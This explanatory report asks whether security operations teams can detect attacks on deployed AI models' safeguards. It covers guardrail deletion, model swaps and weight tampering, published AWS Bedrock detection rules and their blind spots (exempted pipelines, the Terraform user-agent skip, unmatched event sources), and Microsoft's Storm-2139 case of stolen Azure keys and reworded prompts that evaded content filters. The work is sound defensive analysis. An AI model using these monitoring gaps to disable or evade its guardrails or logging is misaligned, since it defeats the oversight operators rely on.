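# Can Security Operations Teams Detect and Handle Attacks on the Safeguards of Deployed AI Models?

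## What a deployed model's safeguards are and how a security team works

A deployed AI model is one that an organisation has put into service, for example in a customer chatbot, a search tool for staff, or an agent that can act on other computer systems. Companies that run such models use safeguards, meaning anything that limits what a model will say or do. Some safeguards are inside the model and others are in the software around it. Most large companies also have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the organisation's systems for attacks, investigates alerts and starts the response. SOCs developed to deal with stolen passwords, malicious software and network intruders. Whether a SOC could also detect that someone had removed a safeguard from an AI model, and then restore it, depends on what the safeguards consist of and what the team can see.

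### One request, layer by layer

A claims handler at an insurer might ask an AI assistant to summarise a customer's file and email the customer a decision.

The application first identifies the handler. Access permissions then determine which files the handler may open and which tools the assistant may use on the handler's behalf. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends access controls both on the running model, so that only identified users can query it, and on the stored model files, so that few employees can reach them.

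The message next goes through a guardrail, a safeguard outside the model. This is usually a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. The filter may be a list of forbidden patterns or a second AI model that classifies text. At the insurer, it might block a message that contains a bank card number or tries to persuade the assistant to ignore its rules.

The application combines whatever passes the filter with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user's message. In its system prompt, the insurer might tell the assistant to discuss only claims, treat text inside customer files as information and never as instructions, and ask for human approval before sending anything.

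The model itself runs only at this point. Its weights, which are numbers stored in files and loaded into memory, determine how it responds to any input. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the weights, so an administrator has no separate refusal component to inspect or switch off. MITRE warns that fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can still undo this tendency.

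The model has to call tools to fetch the file and send the email. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control. Some, such as a permission check on the email tool, hold whatever text the model produces. Others, such as a trained refusal or a line in the system prompt, only make bad behaviour less likely.

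The finished email passes an output guardrail, and the application logs the exchange. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) list the minimum that log should contain: the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls, the queries to any document store, and the identity of the user behind each interaction. They add that such logs are full of personal data and need strict access controls. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would also record the model version, the decisions of the policy checks and the results of the safety filters. Without those fields, an investigator could read what the assistant told the handler but not know which model produced it or whether any guardrail checked it.

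Each of these layers is stored somewhere and can be changed. The weights are files on disk that are loaded into memory when the model runs. The system prompt is text in a code repository or database. Guardrails and logging are often settings in a cloud account, which an administrator changes through the control plane, the interface for configuring a cloud service rather than using it. In a large company, different teams tend to own these systems, and the SOC may receive logs from only some of them.

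### Removal, swap and tampering

Safeguard removal means deleting, disabling or weakening a layer without approval, such as by removing the guardrail, rewriting the system prompt or turning off logging. The closest ATLAS entry, Modify AI Agent Configuration, covers altered system prompts and disabled security settings, including the setting that makes an agent wait for a human before a risky action. According to MITRE, such a change remains after any single agent is gone and affects every agent that shares the configuration.

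In a model swap, somebody replaces the approved model behind a service with another one, and the surrounding layers can all stay in place. The replacement might be an older version, a cheaper product, or a publicly available "uncensored" variant whose makers have trained out the refusals. It can accept the same requests and return text in the same format, so the application may keep running without an error.

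Tampering changes a model's weights through direct editing, training on poisoned data or unapproved fine-tuning, while the model's name and place in the system stay the same. The altered model may stop refusing harmful requests. It may also have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a backdoored model can pass standard benchmarks because the benchmarks do not contain the trigger.

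The boundaries are not always clear. In July 2026 MITRE added an entry for attacks on the template that some model files include alongside the weights. The template combines the system prompt and the user's message into the text that the model receives, so an attacker who edits it can add hidden instructions without changing the weights. A checksum (a short value computed from a file's contents) of the whole file would reveal the edit, but comparing only the weights would not.

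In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user's prompts get around a safeguard that remains intact. The ATLAS entry for jailbreaks is broader, covering clever prompting, altered weights and removed guardrails. That grouping makes sense for describing what an attacker gains, but it combines cases that leave quite different evidence for a defender. After a jailbreak by prompt, the weights, settings and model version are unchanged, and the traces are in the conversation. Removing safeguards, swapping models and tampering with weights all require the ability to change the model or its safeguards, which points to an insider, an outsider with an insider's credentials, or someone further up the supply chain. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's list of what a privileged insider can do includes unsafe policy changes, abuse of the logs and blocking a return to an earlier version. They suggest long-standing corporate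 security defences, such as approval workflows, audit logs and a rule that no one person can both make and approve a change.

### From log line to recovery

Suppose somebody turns off the antivirus software on an insurer's payroll server. The server writes a log entry with the time, the account and the action. This entry is an example of telemetry, the logs and measurements that systems send to the security team. The SIEM (security information and event management) system collects telemetry and runs detection rules over it. A detection rule is a stored query that raises an alert when telemetry matches a suspicious pattern. A typical rule raises an alert when antivirus is disabled on a critical server.

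An analyst picks up the alert and triages it, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and how fast the team must act. She checks whether anyone had scheduled maintenance and calls the administrator whose account appears in the log. If nobody can explain the change, she declares an incident. The team contains it by disconnecting the server from the network and locking the account, then removes whatever the intruder left behind, restores the server from a clean copy and monitors it for a while. Each common type of incident has a playbook, a written procedure for handling it.

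*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the US government's guidance on this work, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It groups the work into six functions: Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The previous edition, from 2012, explained in detail how to handle incidents. The new one leaves most of that out because the details now vary too much between technologies and change too fast for a fixed document. It instead lists outcomes to achieve, so a company has to work out for itself what each would mean for an AI assistant.

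Some security practices carry over to model safeguards with little effort. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to monitor configurations for deviations from security baselines, which are trusted records of the approved state. They also recommend monitoring protection mechanisms, which on any ordinary reading include guardrails, for signs of tampering.

In security operations, an event is any observable occurrence on a computer system. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates security policy. If an engineer deletes a guardrail as part of an approved migration, the deletion is only an event. The same deletion is an incident if the engineer had no approval or if somebody else was using the engineer's account, even though the log entry would be identical.

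### Two catalogues of attack techniques

Many SOC analysts write their detection rules using ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques drawn from real-world observations. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* shows users of its SIEM how to label each rule with an ATT&CK tactic and technique, so that a team can see which techniques its rules cover.

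That remapping became necessary in April 2026, when version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Stealth covers hiding. Defense Impairment covers adversaries who disable, degrade or compromise security controls, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. Deleting an AI guardrail fits that description well enough to give the analyst a familiar label for it.

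MITRE modelled ATLAS, its catalogue for AI, on ATT&CK and intends the two to be used together. The July 2026 release has sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and grades each technique by maturity. Jailbreaks are graded "Realized", which means attackers have used them in actual incidents. Poisoned weights and modified agent configurations, two of the changes that concern a SOC here, have the lower grade "Demonstrated", which means people have shown them working on realistic systems. The grades are a rough guide to how much field experience there is with each technique.

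### Five tests

A catalogue entry describes an attack. It does not tell an insurer's SOC which log to collect, what query to run or whom to ring. A threat has become operational, in the sense that a night shift could deal with it, when it passes five tests:

1. The change leaves a record.
2. An approved baseline exists.
3. A rule fires on the change, with a tolerable number of false alarms.
4. An analyst can establish whether the change was authorised.
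5. A rehearsed action restores the safeguard.

Nelson and colleagues ask for something close to each of these for computer systems in general. AI models complicate all five.

Attackers may target logging, which is one of the safeguards, and logs are of little use if an attacker can erase them or prevent them from being written. Under the NIST guidance, organisations constantly transfer log data to a small number of log servers. If the assistant's administrators cannot access those servers, an intruder with an administrator's account can stop new entries but cannot rewrite old ones, and a rule can detect when the assistant suddenly stops sending logs.

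The baseline differs by layer. For a system prompt it is the approved text, and for a model file it is a checksum computed when the company approved the file. A customer who rents a model through a supplier's interface has no file to check, so they need another way to tell whether the model has changed.

False alarms are largely a matter of arithmetic. Imagine that the insurer's engineers make 200 legitimate changes a month to prompts, filters and model versions, and that a malicious change comes along once in two years. A rule that fires on every change will produce 4,800 false alarms for the one that counts, and analysts will have stopped reading them long before it arrives. If the rule instead fires only on changes without a matching approval ticket, and 98 per cent of the legitimate ones have a ticket, the false alarms fall to 96 over the two years, or about one a week. A SOC can live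 with that. (An attacker who can file and approve a ticket gets past the rule, which is one reason for keeping those powers in separate hands.)

The arithmetic also shows how much the analyst depends on the company's change records. A log shows which account made a change, but a thief using stolen credentials appears under the victim's name. To judge a change, the analyst needs an approval to compare it with, a person who can confirm it, and some idea of what it does. A revised system prompt may run to several pages, and the one sentence that loosens a restriction may look harmless to someone who did not write the original.

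A team can restore a guardrail quickly if someone has kept a copy of its settings. Restoring model weights from a backup made after the tampering brings the tampering back, so the NIST instruction to check restoration assets before using them matters here. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that fixing an incident may involve prompts, filters, stored memories, adapters, tool permissions or the model version, and they call for written procedures specific to language models, including one for rolling a model back. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published an incident response framework of roughly this kind. Meghnagi and colleagues add that any of these repairs can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so the team has to rerun a standing set of tests before it declares the system restored.

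### Ordinary detections, or attacks the SOC will miss

Practitioners disagree about how much of this work can become routine. IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC*, by Suman Madugula, a manager in the company's cybersecurity services, is optimistic. It proposes turning ATLAS techniques into "detection hypotheses" that a SIEM can act on. Data poisoning would show up as an anomaly in a data pipeline, and a supply chain compromise as a failed integrity check on a model file. The incident would then go through standard triage, and automated playbooks can slow the model's traffic, roll the model back or isolate the pipeline.

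The optimism is about what a SOC could become. Madugula says today's SOC would miss these attacks because the logs look normal, the access is authorised and the service stays up. When a model misbehaves, data scientists retune it and engineers inspect the pipeline, but in this account nobody asks whether an adversary is responsible. The SOC also lacks the telemetry to tell an attack from ordinary drift and the authority to intervene in AI pipelines. The article gives no worked rule, false alarm rate or incident in which the conversion succeeded, and IBM sells a SIEM. Published rules do exist for some changes, such as deleting guardrails in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models.

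In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance in August 2026, Meghnagi and three other Deloitte Italy consultants argue that many AI incidents "would never trip a traditional SOC detection". Their example is a customer chatbot that an attacker manipulates into revealing another user's data. On the network, this is "just another API call with a 200 response code", the code for a successful request. The harm is in what the words mean, and attackers can phrase the same request in endless ways. They argue that incident response also suffers, because conventional procedures assume that systems behave consistently, that patches can fix flaws and that evidence is in familiar places. A malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next, so investigators have to reconstruct events from the logs and can't rely on reproducing them.

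They still give the SOC a role in monitoring AI, and their ninety-day plan has it add detections for odd sequences of tool calls and unusual volumes of document retrieval, which is close to what IBM recommends. Part of their claim is true by definition, because they count something as an AI security incident only if it comes through attack vectors "that are not identifiable with traditional security systems". They list prompt injection (text that a model wrongly treats as instructions), data poisoning, model poisoning and supply chain attacks, tool poisoning, and rogue agents. Tampered weights fall under model poisoning, but deleted guardrails and swapped models are not on the list.

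## Deleted guardrails in Amazon Bedrock and the rules that detect them

Deleted guardrails fall outside the Deloitte consultants' definition of an AI incident because conventional security systems can detect a deletion. In Amazon Bedrock, for example, guardrails are settings in the customer's own Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, so deleting one produces the same kind of log entry as deleting a database. Several security vendors have published rules that detect these entries.

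### The record of a deletion

A Bedrock guardrail is a named set of policies that Bedrock applies when an application calls a model. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026), a detection rule with notes for analysts, mentions policies on content, topics, words and sensitive information. The insurer might use a topic policy to keep its claims assistant from giving medical advice, and a sensitive-information policy to stop it from repeating bank card numbers.

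An application can specify a guardrail in each call to the model, so a careless developer can leave it out. Administrators can protect against that omission by enforcing a guardrail on every call. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes enforcement for a single account or for all the accounts in an organisation. The organisation-wide version became generally available in April, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). It gives administrators a single control point, so an intruder who gains access to it can remove the enforced guardrail from every assistant in the company at once.

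CloudTrail logs what users, roles and services do in a customer's AWS account. A role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, CloudTrail captures all calls to Bedrock, whether made from the web console or by a script. If the company creates a "trail", CloudTrail continuously copies the events to a storage bucket, where the SIEM can collect them.

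When someone deletes a guardrail, the event is named DeleteGuardrail and its source is bedrock.amazonaws.com. It also gives an analyst the time of the call, the guardrail's identifier, the identity and access key used to make the call, the IP address, and the user agent, a line of text in which the client software identifies itself. The event contains no reference to an approval.

CloudTrail's record may be incomplete because AWS services deliver events to it on a "best effort basis", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock events*. The absence of an event is therefore weak evidence that nobody changed or deleted the guardrail.

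### Rules for deletions and updates

The narrowest rules match only the deletion. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete GuardRails*, written for the company's SIEM, matches any CloudTrail event with the Bedrock source and the name DeleteGuardrail. It doesn't check whether the deletion succeeded, so it also matches failed attempts. Splunk ships the rule switched off. Once a customer turns it on, it runs every hour on the hour and searches the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier. If somebody deletes the insurer's guardrail at 13:45, the 14:00 search finds it, but a deletion at 13:55 isn't found until the 15:00 search.

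Splunk gives the finding a risk score of 50. It expects false alarms when administrators replace outdated guardrails, clean up after tests or consolidate controls, and it suggests an allowlist of people who regularly do such work.

Pedrinazzi's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted* (2026) expresses the same condition in Sigma, a shared format that teams translate into their own SIEM's query language. The rule is dated 10 July 2026 and has medium severity and "experimental" status. The only false positive it lists is a legitimate deletion by an authorised identity, which is true but gives an analyst little guidance. Pedrinazzi's companion rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Updated* (2026), has the same date and severity and matches UpdateGuardrail. Panther's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Updated or Deleted* covers both calls in one rule.

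Updates matter because an intruder does not have to delete a guardrail to get rid of it. Emptying it of policies has much the same effect, and the guardrail still appears in the account's list. Elastic's rule, created on 4 June 2026, covers four calls:

- DeleteGuardrail
- UpdateGuardrail
- DeleteEnforcedGuardrailConfiguration, which removes an enforced guardrail setting
- PutEnforcedGuardrailConfiguration, which creates or overwrites one

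Elastic runs the rule every five minutes and rates it medium, with a risk score of 47. The rule matches only successful calls, so an intruder who tries to delete a guardrail without the required permission would trigger Splunk's rule but not Elastic's.

The rule comes with a short investigation guide. The analyst first looks at the identity, access key, IP address and user agent, and checks that a change request exists and that the identity is allowed to manage guardrails. For an update, she reads the request parameters to see which policies the change removed or weakened. For a deletion, she checks whether any application still refers to the guardrail. She then looks for model calls around the same time, changes to logging by the same identity, and earlier calls that list or read guardrails, since an intruder usually has to find a guardrail before changing it.

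If the change was unauthorised, Elastic tells the team to restore the guardrail to its approved state, reconnect it to the affected applications and disable the access key. Restoring the guardrail is easy if the company keeps its settings in a code repository. If an engineer built it by hand in the web console, there may be no approved copy, and the team might have to reconstruct the settings from the parameters in older CloudTrail events.

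Elastic's description of its query includes creating a new guardrail version to put a weakened configuration into effect, but none of the four calls in the query creates a version. A team that wants an alert at that step has to add the call to the query.

Elastic's query would also miss someone turning off organisation-wide enforcement of a guardrail. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, administrators set up this enforcement with a policy in AWS Organizations, a separate service for managing many accounts together, and attach the policy to the whole organisation, a unit or a single account. Detaching the policy would also happen through AWS Organizations, so the query would not match, because it requires events from Bedrock. Elastic does have a rule for an account that tries to leave its organisation. The enforced guardrail would presumably no longer apply to an account that left.

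AWS has also added a second way to reach Bedrock models. CloudTrail records its events under a different source, bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. The published guardrail rules match only events from the original source, so they would miss any configuration calls recorded under the new one.

The vendors also label the deletion differently in ATT&CK. Splunk classifies it as disabling or modifying a cloud log, although a guardrail is not a log. Pedrinazzi uses the broader parent technique, Disable or Modify Tools. The 25 September 2026 version of Elastic's rule still had a Defense Evasion label from before ATT&CK's April reorganisation. A SOC that measures its coverage by counting ATT&CK labels could therefore count the same deletion three times or miss it entirely.

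### Logging, reasoning policies and API keys

Besides CloudTrail, a Bedrock customer can turn on model invocation logging, which stores the prompts and responses themselves. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) matches successful calls that delete or overwrite this logging configuration. Elastic rates the rule high severity, with a risk score of 73, because one such call can disable every detection that depends on prompts and responses. Overwriting is less obvious than deleting because logging continues, but the records go to a bucket that the defenders do not monitor.

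Its expected false positives come from onboarding, migrations to a new log destination and compliance changes. If a configuration was overwritten, the analyst checks whether the company owns and monitors the new destination. If not, the team restores the old destination, confirms that records are arriving again, and treats everything sent to the new one as exposed, which at an insurer could include customers' claims.

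Other vendors concentrate on deletion. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock model invocations disabled* and Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* detect a deleted logging configuration but not a redirected one, and Splunk's rule is disabled by default. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS Bedrock model invocation logging deletion* has a default severity of low. The same event could therefore be at the top of one company's alert queue and near the bottom of another's, depending on which product the SOC bought. Elastic's rating seems better suited to a company that relies on those logs, since any investigation of what an unfiltered model told people would need them.

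All of these rules depend on CloudTrail, which an intruder may also attack. The website detection.fyi republishes Elastic rules that detect when someone stops a trail, deletes it or sets it to omit management events, which include configuration changes. Elastic warns that a trail set to omit these events still looks active and healthy in the console. If the SIEM has no other source of events, deleting a guardrail afterwards raises no alert. An analyst who receives an alert about CloudTrail should therefore check the guardrails directly.

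Bedrock has another output check, the Automated Reasoning policy, which tests a model's answers against formal rules. An insurer could use one to check statements about which claims its insurance covers. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Automated Reasoning Safety Policy Tampering* (2026), a medium-severity rule published on 4 June, matches the deletion of such a policy and updates to the policy or its annotations, but not routine builds and tests. Elastic lists policy tuning, governance changes and the dismantling of old environments as false positives. During triage, it asks analysts to determine whether another control has replaced a deleted policy and whether an update loosens the checks.

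The clearest sign of an attack may be the type of credential. A Bedrock API key lets whoever holds it call models, and thieves use stolen keys to run models at the victim's expense. The keys are meant for asking models questions, but their default permissions also allow some destructive changes. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* (2026), dated 6 July and rated high, uses a marker that CloudTrail adds to every call made with such a key. It matches eight calls, including deleting a guardrail, deleting or redirecting invocation logging, and deleting custom models. It also matches denied attempts, because Elastic considers the attempt itself suspicious.

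Legitimate automation that manages Bedrock with an API key could trigger the rule, but this should be rare. UpdateGuardrail is not one of the eight calls, so loosening a guardrail with a key, if the key permits it, would trigger only the medium-severity rule. When somebody creates a long-term key in the console, AWS also creates a user account behind it, which a hurried analyst could overlook. Elastic advises checking that account for ordinary access keys that an intruder may have added, because they keep working after the team revokes the API key.

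### Model calls with no guardrail attached

A developer, or an intruder with a developer's access, can edit an application so that its requests no longer specify its guardrail. The guardrail remains in the account with all its policies, and the edit makes no configuration call to Bedrock, so none of the rules above would match the edit.

Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) searches the invocation logs for calls with no guardrail identifier and raises a medium-severity alert when one user makes more than five. Elastic created it in November 2024 and updated it in March 2025. According to its description, the calls must fall within one minute. The query sorts the calls into one-minute periods but then counts them by user alone, so six calls spread over the whole search period are enough to trigger the alert.

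That makes the rule noisier than its description suggests. Elastic expects false alarms from people who test new models or policies without guardrails. A busy application that never had a guardrail would also exceed the limit almost immediately. To use the rule, the insurer would need a baseline list of the applications that should have a guardrail.

The rule is still useful because it detects the effect of a missing safeguard, whatever the cause. However, it does not work if somebody has turned off invocation logging, and it does not detect a weakened guardrail, because the calls still contain the identifier.

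### Loosening, tightening and the deployment pipeline

Suppose one engineer at the insurer adds legal advice to the guardrail's forbidden topics and another removes medical advice from them. CloudTrail records both edits as UpdateGuardrail events, and the rules treat them alike, even though the title of Elastic's rule contains the word "Weakened". A single update can also tighten one policy while loosening another.

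The analyst can tell the difference by comparing the new settings with the approved ones. A SIEM could make the comparison automatically, but somebody would have to supply the approved settings and define "weaker". This is simple for a list of topics, since a missing topic means a weaker guardrail, but much harder when an engineer rewords a topic's description. Elastic also recommends enforcing the guardrail's state through AWS Config, a service that records configuration changes, or through organisation-wide limits on what accounts may do. Those measures could prevent or reverse some changes without waiting for an analyst.

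Most teams will start by reducing the number of alerts. Elastic and Splunk both suggest exempting the identities that normally make these changes. At many companies, the main one is a deployment pipeline, the automated system that installs approved changes. A hypothetical example shows how much this helps and what its drawbacks are.

A company makes 300 legitimate guardrail changes a month. Its deployment pipeline makes 285 of them (95 per cent) under its own role, and engineers make the other 15 by hand. A rule that matches every change raises 300 false alarms a month, about ten a day. If the SOC exempts the pipeline's role, 15 false alarms remain, about one every two days, and an analyst has time to check each one properly.

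The remaining alerts would still reveal an intruder who steals an engineer's password and edits the guardrail directly, but they would miss one who gets into the code repository and changes the file that defines the guardrail. The pipeline would install the weaker version in an ordinary release, and CloudTrail would record the change under the exempt role, which the SOC has configured its SIEM to ignore. The alerts would also miss an intruder who steals the role's credentials, because CloudTrail would record those changes under the same role.

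The SOC can use a narrower exemption that covers the deployment role's changes only when they pass the ticket check from the earlier insurer example. If 98 per cent of the role's changes have a ticket, the pipeline adds only about six false alarms a month, for a total of 21. An intruder who has the role's credentials but no ticket now raises an alert. None of the published rules includes this check, because it needs data from the company's own ticketing system. Elastic leaves the check to the analyst.

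Elastic also has a rule that detects AWS keys used both from GitHub Actions, a service for running pipelines, and from other infrastructure. It could catch a thief who uses stolen pipeline keys elsewhere. A poisoned file in the repository would not trigger the rule, because the real pipeline makes the call from its usual infrastructure.

Elastic added its own exemption in the version of the guardrail rule dated 25 September. The query now skips any event whose user agent contains the word "Terraform", the name of a widely used tool for managing cloud settings through code. The version published in June did not have this condition. The change will spare many customers a large number of alerts, but it is broader than exempting a role because it applies to anyone who uses Terraform, including an intruder with stolen credentials. The user agent is also only what the client software reports about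 itself. A company that uses Terraform for all its guardrails would get almost no alerts from the new version. Elastic updated its logging rule on the same day without adding the exemption.

Nobody seems to have published a measured false alarm rate for these rules. Elastic labels the noise from its guardrail rule "Unknown" and the noise from its logging rule "Low". Splunk reports that its guardrail rule passes automated tests, which show that the query finds a deletion in sample data, but how often the rule would raise false alarms depends on the customer.

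### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Google Cloud have comparable filters, but published rules for changes to them are hard to find.

Graeber's *Artificial authentication* gives queries for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. They find events such as new model deployments, uploads of training files and the listing of API keys, but none detects a change to the content filter. The closest substitute is a response header that indicates whether Microsoft's content safety filter ran. A company can record this header by putting an API gateway in front of the model, and could then write its own version of Elastic's rule for calls without a guardrail.

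Finding the person responsible may be harder on Azure. Graeber explains that when a caller uses an API key, Azure's diagnostic log records no identity for the request and hides the last part of the caller's IP address. The log does include an identity if the caller signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service.

Elastic's rules for Azure OpenAI cover other problems. *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* detects unusual access and large transfers, and *Azure OpenAI Insecure Output Handling* detects empty responses. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, has built-in rule templates, including for prompt injection, but stored logs raise no alerts until somebody enables a rule, according to Microsoft's *Enable AI-specific analytics rules for prompt injection detection*. Customers who want an alert for a weakened Azure filter will probably have to write the rule themselves.

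Google's counterpart to a guardrail is a Model Armor template, which sets filters and their thresholds. According to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*, customers can choose whether Model Armor logs the creation, updating and deletion of templates. Administrators can also set minimum filters (floor settings) that projects inherit. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that a project can disable the inherited settings, which removes their checks from its templates and Gemini workloads. A SOC would want to know immediately when a project does this, but there appears to be no widely available detection rule for it.

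Google does have an advantage in audit logging. It always writes Admin Activity audit logs, and customers cannot disable them, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection*. If those logs record changes to the floor settings, as one would expect, an intruder could not keep a change out of them by turning off logging first.

### Changing the model behind an endpoint

Detection rules cover model swaps less thoroughly. An application reaches a model through an address called an endpoint, which can stay the same when the model behind it changes.

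The closest Bedrock rule is Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered* (2026), published on 4 June with medium severity. It matches any successful call to import a model, deploy a custom model, or create or register an endpoint for a model from Amazon's marketplace. The analyst checks for an onboarding ticket, confirms that the model file came from a company-owned storage bucket, and looks for applications that have started to call the new model. Machine learning teams make these changes routinely, and Elastic again allows customers to exempt approved pipelines.

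The rule matches the arrival of a model, so it would miss a swap to one already available in the account. Somebody could make that swap by changing the model's name in the application's code, without making any of the four calls. To detect it, the SOC would have to compare the names in the invocation logs with an approved list, or test the model's answers. Azure's request logs would also allow the name comparison, since Graeber's samples include the model's name and version for each call.

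A Bedrock agent combines a model with instructions and tools. An administrator can similarly rewrite its instructions or point its alias, the fixed name that applications call, to a different version. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* covers both changes, but it is a "new terms" rule, which alerts only on combinations of values that have not appeared recently. Elastic uses this type to reduce noise from routine work. A deployment role that updates agents every week could soon stop triggering alerts, much as if it were exempt. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Provisioned Model Throughput Tampering* (2026) covers changes to reserved model capacity, but Elastic wrote it to catch runaway bills and outages.

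Companies that host their own models on AWS often use SageMaker instead of Bedrock. In SageMaker, a single call, UpdateEndpoint, replaces the running model without taking the endpoint offline, according to *Update an Amazon SageMaker Endpoint*, Deepgram's guide for customers of its speech models. No widely shared rule seems to detect this call. Elastic's SageMaker rules cover other activity, such as *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*, which concerns permissions.

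A SOC could build its own alert from the events that SageMaker sends in near real time when an endpoint's status changes, which are described in AWS's *Events that Amazon SageMaker AI sends to Amazon EventBridge*. The alert would go off at every legitimate model release, so the team would again need approval records to compare it with. The team would also have to act fast, because in Deepgram's case SageMaker moves all the traffic to the new servers in one step and then shuts down the old ones.

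## Storm-2139 and stolen access to Azure OpenAI

The Bedrock rules detect changes to a customer's settings, but an attacker with a stolen key may not need to change any. In 2024 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used keys stolen from other companies to make prohibited images on Azure OpenAI, apparently without changing their settings. The companies paid for the requests, but it was Microsoft that reported finding the abuse.

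### From exposed keys to a lawsuit

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service. Azure's keys have 52 random characters, so nobody is likely to guess one. In May 2025, Microsoft said its customers had left the stolen keys exposed on a public platform. But Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the main court filing in the case, says the company doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. It describes systematic theft from several customers, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and adds that keys can leak when developers write them into source code and keep the code in a public repository.

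According to the complaint, the group built an application with a simple form for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model. It also built a reverse proxy, a server that stands between users and a service and forwards their requests. Together, the two tools sent requests to Azure that contained a stolen key and imitated a customer's traffic. The proxy returned the images to the user and saved copies on a computer in Virginia.

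The requests still had to get past Azure's safeguards, which include filters on prompts and outputs and a step that rewrites image prompts to make them safer. The application told users when a filter had rejected a prompt, and its makers designed it to stop Azure from rewriting prompts. Users reworded rejected prompts and shared what worked. Microsoft says they made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

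Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The company found the abuse in late July 2024. It sued ten unidentified people on 19 December, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It also seized a website under a court order before the case became public in January 2025. The amended complaint of 27 February names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. This account comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff in the civil suit.

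### Who noticed the abuse

Microsoft says the case began on a Friday afternoon, when its AI incident detection team learned that somebody was using a customer's key to get around the safeguards on an image generator. The team revoked the key, then saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board and escalated to a company-wide response.

In the complaint, Microsoft says it discovered the prohibited content first and only later established that the keys were stolen. It does not say whether a classifier, an employee or an outside tip led to the discovery. Azure's abuse monitoring could plausibly have found the content, since its classifiers score prompts and outputs for harm, other software looks for repeated or severe violations in each customer's use, and authorised employees may review what the software flags.

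Neither account mentions a customer who noticed anything, but this is weak evidence that none did, since Microsoft had little reason to include such a detail in a lawsuit against the thieves. Neither account says how long the thieves had been active. The earliest specific date in the complaint is 26 July. That may be the day of the discovery, since it was a Friday, but Microsoft alleges that the scheme began earlier.

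Monitoring for harmful content can also miss stolen access. The amended complaint lists seven unnamed users, three of whom did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms. Microsoft describes those three as newly discovered, seven months after the first key came to light. A harm classifier is unlikely to flag someone who uses a stolen key to write ordinary computer code, but the victim still pays for the usage.

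### What a customer could have seen

A customer has some evidence without setting anything up. According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, Azure automatically collects metrics (running counts and measurements) and an activity log of operations on each resource, such as its creation. Microsoft's current list of metrics includes the number of requests, the number the content filter judged harmful, the number it blocked, and a count of potentially abusive users. The customer can break most of these down by deployment (a particular installation of a model) and can set an alert on any of them. The list may have been shorter in July 2024.

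An example with invented figures illustrates how well such alerts might work. Suppose the insurer's marketing department sends 50 image requests a day and the filter blocks one. Thieves using its key add 400 requests, and the filter blocks 100 of them. Total requests rise ninefold and blocked requests go from 1 to 101, so even a crude threshold would raise an alert. Now suppose the victim is a large retailer that sends 50,000 requests a day, of which the filter blocks 50. The same theft adds only 0.8 per cent to its traffic, which nobody would notice, but triples its blocked requests from 50 to 150.

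The blocked count is therefore the better signal for a busy customer, but it becomes less useful if the thieves spread their requests across many customers. Storm-2139's proxy had a list of Azure endpoints it could use. If it divided those 400 requests equally among 20 customers, the retailer's blocked count would rise only from 50 to 55. The count would also fall as users learned to word prompts that the filter accepts.

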